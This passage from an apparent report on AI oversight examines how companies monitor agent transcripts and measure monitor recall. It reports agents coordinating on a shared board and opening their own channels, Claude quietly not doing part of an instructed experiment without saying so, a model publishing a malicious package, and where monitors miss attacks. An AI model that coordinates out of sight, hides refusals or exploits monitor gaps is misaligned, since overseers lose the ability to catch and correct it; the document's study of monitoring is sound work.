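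Grouping transcripts by whether any model has ever solved the task could also be useful. According to OpenAI's figures, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company that keeps the results of earlier attempts could identify the unsolved tasks in advance and read their transcripts together.

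Nobody discovered any of the incidents described here by clustering transcripts, so the evidence for clustering comes from tests. In *Hodoscope*, comparing groups of agents led reviewers to confirmed problems after far less reading than uniform sampling did.

#### Shared logs

Logging what agents write to a shared place avoids most of the comparisons, because the log directly records their contact with each other. METR's investigators worked from a copy of the message board as well as about 1,300 transcripts. They used the board to chart the number and subject of messages hour by hour, and estimated that about 60% of the activity concerned Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July.

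Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a smaller incident, an experiment in which Claude improved existing methods as instructed but would not invent new ones, and did not make this refusal clear. According to Mowshowitz, staff found out three days later by reading the experiment's notebook. Anthropic plans to collect the logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them.

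Someone still has to read and understand a shared log. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and relied heavily on AI agents whose analysis was often unreliable. At first the investigators thought the name of the main coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project, and they discovered the mistake only on their third visit. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity, some of it on other message boards. The agents under investigation had created their own channels, and a company can log only the channels it knows about.

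#### Longer data retention

Comparing transcripts over time requires keeping the earlier ones. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the requests in a long hacking campaign may each look harmless. According to the commentary on its Risk Report, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen customer accounts against those customers, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is direct evidence that retention helps, though it does not show how many such attacks Anthropic missed.

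A thirty-day retention period would have been too short for the incidents above. OpenAI's agents posted their first known message on 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July. Anthropic found its January incident in August, at least six months later, and could do so only because it still had the transcript. But longer retention reduces privacy, and some customers have chosen Anthropic's service on the condition that it keeps none of their data.

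### Incidents that nobody notices

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The list can't show how often agents cause harm, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported. The number of known incidents also depends on whether anyone searches for them. Anthropic's evaluation incidents became known because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

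According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That would make their records easier to compare, but the records would still omit incidents that nobody noticed.

Comparing two separate searches can sometimes give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one search finds *n*₁ incidents, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents, and its wider search found four, including those three. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4/3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain undiscovered.

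The formula assumes that the searches miss incidents independently. Anthropic's searches were not independent, because both looked for internet access and staff knew about all four incidents before the wider search began. If four more incidents had left no sign of internet access, both searches would have missed them and the estimate would still be four.

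## Whether tests of monitors predict performance in use

Known incidents are too few to measure a monitor's recall. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found seven harmful runs, and a monitor that flagged all seven could still have a true recall of only 65%. The runs are also similar. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all seven happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

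Researchers therefore measure recall on synthetic attack transcripts, which they can make by the hundred. If a monitor flags 990 of 1,000, its recall on transcripts of that sort is almost certainly between 98% and 99.5%. Its recall on real harm could be much lower, because real harm may come in a different mixture. If *w* is the share of real harmful transcripts that belong to each kind, and *R* is the monitor's recall on that kind, then

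recall in use = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + *w*₃*R*₃ + …

A test gives the same sum with the test-makers' shares in place of the real ones. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of harm | Recall | Share of test transcripts | Share of real harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obviously destructive commands | 99% | 70% | 20% |
| Unauthorised changes that look routine | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| A kind that nobody thought to test | 10% | 0% | 20% |

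This monitor scores 87% in the test but catches 58% of real harm. If the company publishes recall for each kind of harm, outsiders can redo the calculation with a different guess about how much of the real harm is of the first two kinds, but they can't account for the third kind because its recall is unknown.

### How test transcripts differ from real ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how much the choice of test transcripts matters. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026) reports that a monitor OpenAI formerly used missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers produced the attacks. If such a monitor flagged 80 harmful transcripts in a year, the lower rate would imply that it missed none, and the higher rate that it missed about 24.

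The way researchers make a test transcript can leave traces in it. For example, an agent that has been told to complete a "side task" may repeat that phrase in its reasoning, and monitors often quote the phrase when they flag the transcript. A real agent would be unlikely to leave this clue, so the test overstates recall. Other traces make a monitor more likely to excuse an action, so a test can also understate recall.

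Real transcripts also have features that test designers don't anticipate. Anthropic reran its offline monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Griffin and colleagues report that the monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when they could read its reasoning and about 50% when they could not. Access to reasoning had the opposite effect in a METR study of synthetic transcripts, cited by Charnock and colleagues. A company that relied only on the synthetic result would have chosen the worse setting for this incident, though one incident doesn't show that monitors should ignore reasoning.

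Griffin and colleagues want anyone who draws conclusions from such tests to supply a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case for why the results apply to real use. One common argument is that the test is conservative: if a monitor does well against attacks that are harder to detect than anything a deployed agent would do, it should do well in deployment too. But when a monitor fails a very hard test, the company can dismiss the test as unrealistic, and if the researchers make the test easier, they can no longer be sure it is harder than real use. Griffin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

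A company could partly check this without such an argument by writing down the recall it expects from synthetic tests, then running the same monitor on incidents that came to light in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint. If it expects 90% and is right, the monitor would catch six or fewer of ten independent incidents only about 1% of the time, so even ten could expose a large overestimate. The company would still learn little about harm that nobody notices.

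Test results also go out of date. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A company therefore has to retest its monitor when it changes the agents, even if the monitor stays the same.

### What the public figures leave out

Even a perfectly realistic test of the first monitor covers only one step. Suppose that the monitor reads everything and flags 90% of harmful transcripts, that 60% of those survive the later filters, and that reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The share confirmed is

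0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 43%.

If the company published only the 90% figure, outsiders would know only that it confirms at most 90% of harmful transcripts. They couldn't tell which step most needs work. In this example, a perfect first monitor would raise the confirmed share to 48%, while a filter that kept 90% of real cases would raise it to 65%.

This is the core of GovAI's objection to current reporting. GovAI argues that outsiders cannot tell from what OpenAI and Anthropic have made public how well offline monitoring works overall at either company, and it makes five recommendations. The table's second column gives the closest information from the companies' accounts and commentary on them.

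| GovAI's recommendation | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | OpenAI's 99.9% for internal coding traffic in March, and Anthropic's sampling rates in August |
| Report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review | Anthropic's test results for its first two stages |
| Report the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate | Anthropic's statement, without a rate, that reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments |
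| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI's target of an alert within 30 minutes of a flag |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks one might expect | OpenAI's use of recorded incidents as tests |

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of harmful transcripts that a company confirms, provided that harm is as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity and the synthetic transcripts are realistic. But these figures describe one fleet at one time. To predict the effect of doubling the fleet, outsiders would also need the false positive rate and the number of flags that people can review, and neither is among the five recommendations.

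### What outside evaluators can check

Some of the missing information is too sensitive to publish but could be shown to an evaluator working inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this approach to monitors and propose six claims about detection.

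The first claim, about coverage, is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. The second is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", meaning agents running inside the company without its permission. This is a claim about recall for one very serious kind of harm. The third is that the monitors are trusted. Trust matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so a fault in training could affect both the agent and the monitor that reads its transcripts. The multiplication above has no factor for this danger. If the monitor behaved differently in tests and in use, its measured recall would be wrong.

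monika_j and Hobbhahn leave out sandboxes and blocking, and ask whether the company would notice an agent that was undermining its monitor and would disclose the incident properly. A company could therefore satisfy their claims and still suffer damage that it noticed too late to prevent.

Apollo Research has begun a trial of this kind of work at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. One of their questions is whether reasoning about undermining oversight would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Four months gives a snapshot of a system that changes quickly. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

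METR's October review of Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment was much more limited. In the relevant part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes its internal monitoring and how it evaluated its offline monitors. It also argues that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and that harm from a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they could not run the monitors on new transcripts or watch reviewers at work, so their review does not independently measure recall.

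Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced closer access for independent evaluators.

OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the flaws found in the summer's exercise that affected its production safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), but METR has not evaluated this claim. Rein and Kaufman shared the full account of the exercise, a 61-page internal report, with OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

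METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers AI research and not monitoring, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. There is also a security reason to withhold details about monitors, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone avoid it. Both reasons are stronger for prompts, code and example transcripts than for totals. Reporting that 43% of planted cases reached a correct verdict would do little to help a competitor or an attacker.

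### A direct test of span of control

None of these evaluations would show how many agents a monitoring system can oversee. To measure that, a company would plant transcripts it knows are harmful and count how many of them its staff confirm as harmful within a set time, such as one day. It would repeat the count, changing one condition at a time. The span of control is the largest number of agents at which staff still confirm more than a chosen share of the planted transcripts in that time.

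| Condition | Possible levels | Closest work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens | Martin and Roger, and Xu, varied length for monitors alone |
| Number of agents, with one transcript each a week | 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 | Calculations, but no experiment on a whole pipeline |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | Felicia and colleagues varied it when estimating a cascade's cost, and psychologists varied it in visual searches |
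| Review capacity | 50, 500 and 5,000 flags a week | Studies of people who supervise robots and drones |

The company can't change the size of its live fleet for an experiment, but it can replay stored transcripts through a copy of the pipeline in batches of any size. To test the effect of transcript length, it would place the same harmful action among different amounts of harmless work. It also needs harmless transcripts of each length, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the false positive rate for a change in the monitor's ability. Griffin and colleagues leave transcript length to future work, so no experiment has yet combined a wide range of lengths with a wide range of test attacks.

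This test could refute a prediction of the theory. In the normal model with *d′* = 3, recall falls from 75% to 46% when a fleet grows from 5,000 to 50,000 transcripts a week and reviews stay at 50. Raising reviews to 500 should return recall to 75%. If it didn't, fleet size would have an effect of its own, perhaps because larger fleets do more varied work. Some of the planted harm should also be spread over several agents, or the test would miss harm that no single transcript shows.

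About 40 planted transcripts in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish 75% from 46%. Detecting the smaller difference between 24% and 29%, the predicted gain from doubling the reviews in the largest fleet, would take about 1,200 in each condition.

Replays leave out much of what affects people at work, such as interruptions, so the company should also plant cases in live traffic. A few staff would keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from the monitors and reviewers. They would record where any case was missed and how long each verdict took. They would also have to step in before anyone paused real work or cancelled real passwords because of a planted case, and keep the planted cases out of the monitors' training data.

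Planting cases changes the base rate that the company is trying to study. In the fleet of 500,000, about five transcripts a week are harmful, and harmful ones make up about 2.3% of what reviewers see. Planting 100 cases over eight weeks would raise that share to about 8%. Reviewers would probably recognise a higher proportion of them than usual, since people find targets more easily when they are more common. The company could plant cases at several different rates and check whether reviewers miss more of them, proportionally, at the lower rates. Planting only one a week would disturb the work less, but it would take nearly two years to reach 100.

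Anthropic did a small part of this live test by planting five transcripts in a day's traffic. Airports test human screeners in a similar way, with planted images.

A full test would let a company report, for example, that with 500,000 transcripts and 50 reviews a week, staff confirmed 17 of 100 planted cases within a day. The true rate of confirmation within a day for similar cases would probably be between 10% and 26%.
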